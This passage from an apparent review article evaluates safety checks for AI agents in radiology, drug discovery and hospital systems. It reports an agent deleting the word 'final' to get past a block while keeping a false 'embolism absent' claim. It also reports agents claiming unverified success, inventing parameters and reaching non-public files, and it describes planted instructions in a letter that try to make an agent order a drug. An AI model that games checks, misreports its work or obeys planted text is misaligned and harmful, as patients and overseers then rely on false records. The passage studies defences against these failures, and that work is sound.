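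A rule that every claim must cite a source offers little protection here, because the letter is a real document about the right patient. The agent has to recognise that a patient's account of a scan can't replace the radiologist's report. The researchers suggest that software should flag statements that conflict with another source, require agents to state their uncertainty when sources disagree, and ask a person to confirm before a task closes. The last suggestion fits their data well, since 275 of the 502 serious errors (55%) arose when the agent reported that it had finished, and the other 227 when it wrote the summary, draft or status.

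### Two cases of pulmonary embolism

In one run, the checks worked as intended. A patient had a CT scan to monitor a known bulge in the aorta, and the scan unexpectedly showed a large pulmonary embolism with signs of strain on the heart. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the referring doctor. The record also contained the previous day's chest X-ray report, which described fluid around the lung and noted that a radiologist had reported that finding by phone.

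The agent GLM-5.3 spent its first nine tool calls reading the task rules, documents and logged events. In the tenth, it tried to save a summary of the CT scan. It correctly recorded that nobody had communicated the embolism, but it listed the fluid seen on the X-ray as "communicated in person". A doctor who skimmed the summary could have concluded that someone had already passed on the CT results.

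A fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The rule needed only the examination numbers, not medical knowledge, to prevent this error. The agent then removed the statement about the fluid, sent an urgent request for someone to tell the referring doctor about the embolism, and closed the task. With permissions only, the same agent closed the task without sending the request, which was also a serious error. Each configuration was run only once, so the results can't show whether the block prompted the agent to send the request.

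In another scenario, a correct block failed to prevent the harm. Image-analysis software had warned of a possible embolism, and the department's report on the new CT scan was still a draft. The agent cited a scan from another hospital, taken two days earlier, that had shown no embolism. It recorded the embolism as "definitely absent" and described this as the final report. A rule blocked the entry because the record contained no final report. The agent deleted only the word "final" and resubmitted the entry. Both layers accepted it, so the record ruled out an embolism that the patient might have had.

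Of the 170 runs in which the checks correctly blocked at least one action, 41 (24%) still ended with a serious error. When an agent is given only a narrow reason for a block, it can satisfy the rule without reconsidering the claim. In the second case, a more useful message would have warned that the cited scan was older than the one in question.

### Most blocks were unnecessary

With rules alone, 125 of the 196 blocks (64%) were unnecessary, because the blocked actions agreed with the radiologists' reference and would have done no harm. With both layers, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The rule that rejected status claims without a defined check caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks under rules alone, mostly when agents tried to report completion.

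The checks did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise a blocked action and try again. But some work was still lost. In the collapsed-lung scenario, the checks unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent sent a request for clarification and finished without saving the summary. That run contained no serious error, but someone would still have had to write the summary.

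The checks would be much more disruptive if blocked actions went to staff. At the study's rates, 1,000 runs with both layers would produce about 740 unnecessary interruptions and 350 justified ones, or roughly a dozen unnecessary interruptions for each run saved from a serious error.

Better agents can make this ratio worse. Suppose a share $e$ of proposed actions is wrong, and a check blocks a share $s$ of the wrong actions and a share $f$ of the correct ones. The share of blocks that are justified is then

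$$\frac{e\,s}{e\,s + (1-e)\,f}.$$

When an agent makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the blocks from the same check are justified. A check that stops 60% of wrong actions and 10% of correct ones is justified in 60% of its blocks if the agent is wrong 20% of the time, but in only 24% if the agent is wrong 5% of the time. This may partly explain why only 4 of the rules' 35 blocks of Claude Sonnet 5.5 were justified, compared with 11 of 15 for the more error-prone Gemma-4-31B. A hospital that upgrades its agent should therefore test its checks again.

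A more capable checker did not reduce serious errors. The researchers replaced the Gemma checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the two agents they ran on their own computers, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. The serious error rate was 18.2% with the Claude checker and 16.1% with Gemma, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Claude checker blocked about half as many actions (135 compared with 240), and a similar share of its blocks were justified (28% compared with 32%).

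The researchers conclude that the remaining errors involve content that looks well supported, which a stronger model also tends to accept. That fits the results on misleading documents, but this part of the study covered only two agents in one run each, and the results are compatible with a reduction of up to four percentage points. The researchers had also developed the checker's instructions with Gemma, so the instructions may not have suited Claude as well.

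The experiment used only German text and invented patients, so the error rates don't carry over to real departments. The agents also had careful instructions to preserve uncertainty and ask for clarification, so a hospital with a less careful set-up might gain more from the same checks.

### Designs for research and hospital agents

Other developers have built checks into the structure of a whole system. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes completion gates for research agents. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, divide drug discovery into stages with a check between them. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, propose a restricted computing environment for hospital agents. The evidence for the three designs differs greatly:

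| Design | What the developers tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| EviBound | Its gates, on eight computing tasks | Medical research, or a second model behind the gates |
| Mozi | Accuracy on 88 tasks, and three complete drug searches | Whether its restrictions and checkpoints prevent errors |
| Restricted hospital environment | Searches of 100 patients' records | Any of the security restrictions |

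EviBound has two gates. Before any code runs, the first gate requires a list of evidence that will prove success, including a run number, named output files and measurable results. It rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the second gate queries MLflow, separate software that logs experiments, to confirm that the run exists, has finished and produced the files. Without the gates, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could verify none of them. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the first gate stopped the eighth. The gates added about two minutes to a total of 24.

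The contrast between eight claims and no verified results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent without gates didn't have to log its work in MLflow, and a missing log entry doesn't prove that it never did the work. The case for having two gates is weaker still. Chen reports a false-claim rate of 25% with only the second gate, because two of the eight tasks lacked evidence, but also says that the gate rejected both tasks, so neither false claim would have reached a report. The first gate saved computing time by finding faulty requirements early. According to the task-by-task results, it also blocked a task that had passed with the second gate alone.

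EviBound's gates mainly check that evidence exists, so the analyses that lost 184 eyes from the Moorfields data would probably have passed. EviBound would be more useful against failures like the four missing experiments in *Into the Unknown*, as long as its requirements came from the original plan and not from the program that omitted the experiments.

Outside checks are still rare in research agents. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run a closed research loop, in which results feed into the next experiment without a person in between. Only one had an externally validated check within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents. Seven of the others only reran the work mechanically.

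### Stages and checkpoints in drug discovery

Mozi splits the search for a drug into four stages: choosing a target in the body, finding molecules that might bind to it, expanding the promising ones, and optimising the best. A supervising agent gives each task to a specialised agent that receives only the tools for its role. An agent that searches the literature, for instance, can't start computationally intensive simulations of how molecules bind. Cao and colleagues enforce this by removing all other tools from the agent's list, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

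Between steps, software checks that the data have the right form, for example that a protein structure has no missing parts before the system tries to fit molecules into it. The workflow pauses at important decisions so that a scientist can approve the result, correct a setting or return to an earlier stage. In a search for a Parkinson's disease drug, an expert used such a pause to overrule the software's choice of binding site before the system screened 377,760 compounds. When several binding simulations crashed in a search for a sepsis drug, the workflow ranked those molecules lower and continued with the rest.

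Cao and colleagues write that the design can "completely mitigate error accumulation", but they provide no evidence for this. They never ran Mozi with its checks turned off. Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification questions correctly, compared with 20 for Biomni, an earlier agent running on the same underlying model, but the two systems also differ in their tools and planning. They also report that Mozi's agents repeated failed tool calls and invented parameters, and that identical inputs could lead to different decisions.

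The data checks would also miss the kind of error that Cao and colleagues use to motivate the design, in which an agent picks a form of a protein unrelated to the disease and makes hours of later computation worthless. A complete, correctly formatted file for the wrong form of the protein passes every format check. Only the scientist at the next checkpoint could catch the error, and that depends on the same conditions as any other human review.

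### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Yang and colleagues apply it through the operating system. Each agent runs in an isolated environment with fixed permissions, and it can't open files directly, connect to outside networks or load new code. It can only read and write certain shared documents and use a set of "skills", small programs the hospital has reviewed. An agent that works for patients can write to a symptom log, for example, but not to medication orders.

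An attacker's text might override written instructions, but it can't change what the operating system lets the agent access. If an attacker planted a sentence in a letter instructing the patient's agent to order a drug, the agent might try to obey, but the attempt would fail. The environment also locks a patient's documents while one agent updates them, so two agents can't make conflicting changes at the same time, and it logs every change.

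Yang and colleagues tested only how well the system finds documents. On 300 questions about 100 records from MIMIC-IV, it found about the same share of relevant documents as a standard search method (88%) and returned far fewer irrelevant ones. It did better on questions that covered several episodes of care. These results don't show whether the restrictions would withstand an attack or leave agents enough freedom to do their work.

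Even perfect restrictions can't prevent harmful mistakes in the actions an agent is allowed to take. When permissions were the only safeguard, the radiology agents made serious errors in 19.4% of runs, and all of those errors were actions they had permission to take. An agent that writes medication orders must have access to them, so least privilege can't stop it from ordering the wrong drug for the right patient. Mistakes could also spread from one agent to the next through the shared documents. Reviewing each skill in advance isn't enough either, because agents can combine approved skills in ways nobody has reviewed.

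### Agents that the hospital never approved

A hospital can enforce these limits only on agents it knows about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security or AI strategy in health care, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company with a commercial interest in the problem, and the 72% figure includes AI tools that may not be agents. The figure also doesn't show how many unapproved agents can open patient records.

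In 2024, a meeting agent made by the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Checks in the record system would not have prevented this, because the agent got its information from the conversation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026.

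Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving agents credentials that work only for a particular task and a limited time. This would reduce the damage if someone took over an approved agent, since its access would soon expire. Such credentials would not have kept the Otter agent out of the meeting, because it joined with an ordinary invitation. To prevent that, the hospital would have needed to control who could join the call and remove former staff from the invitation list.
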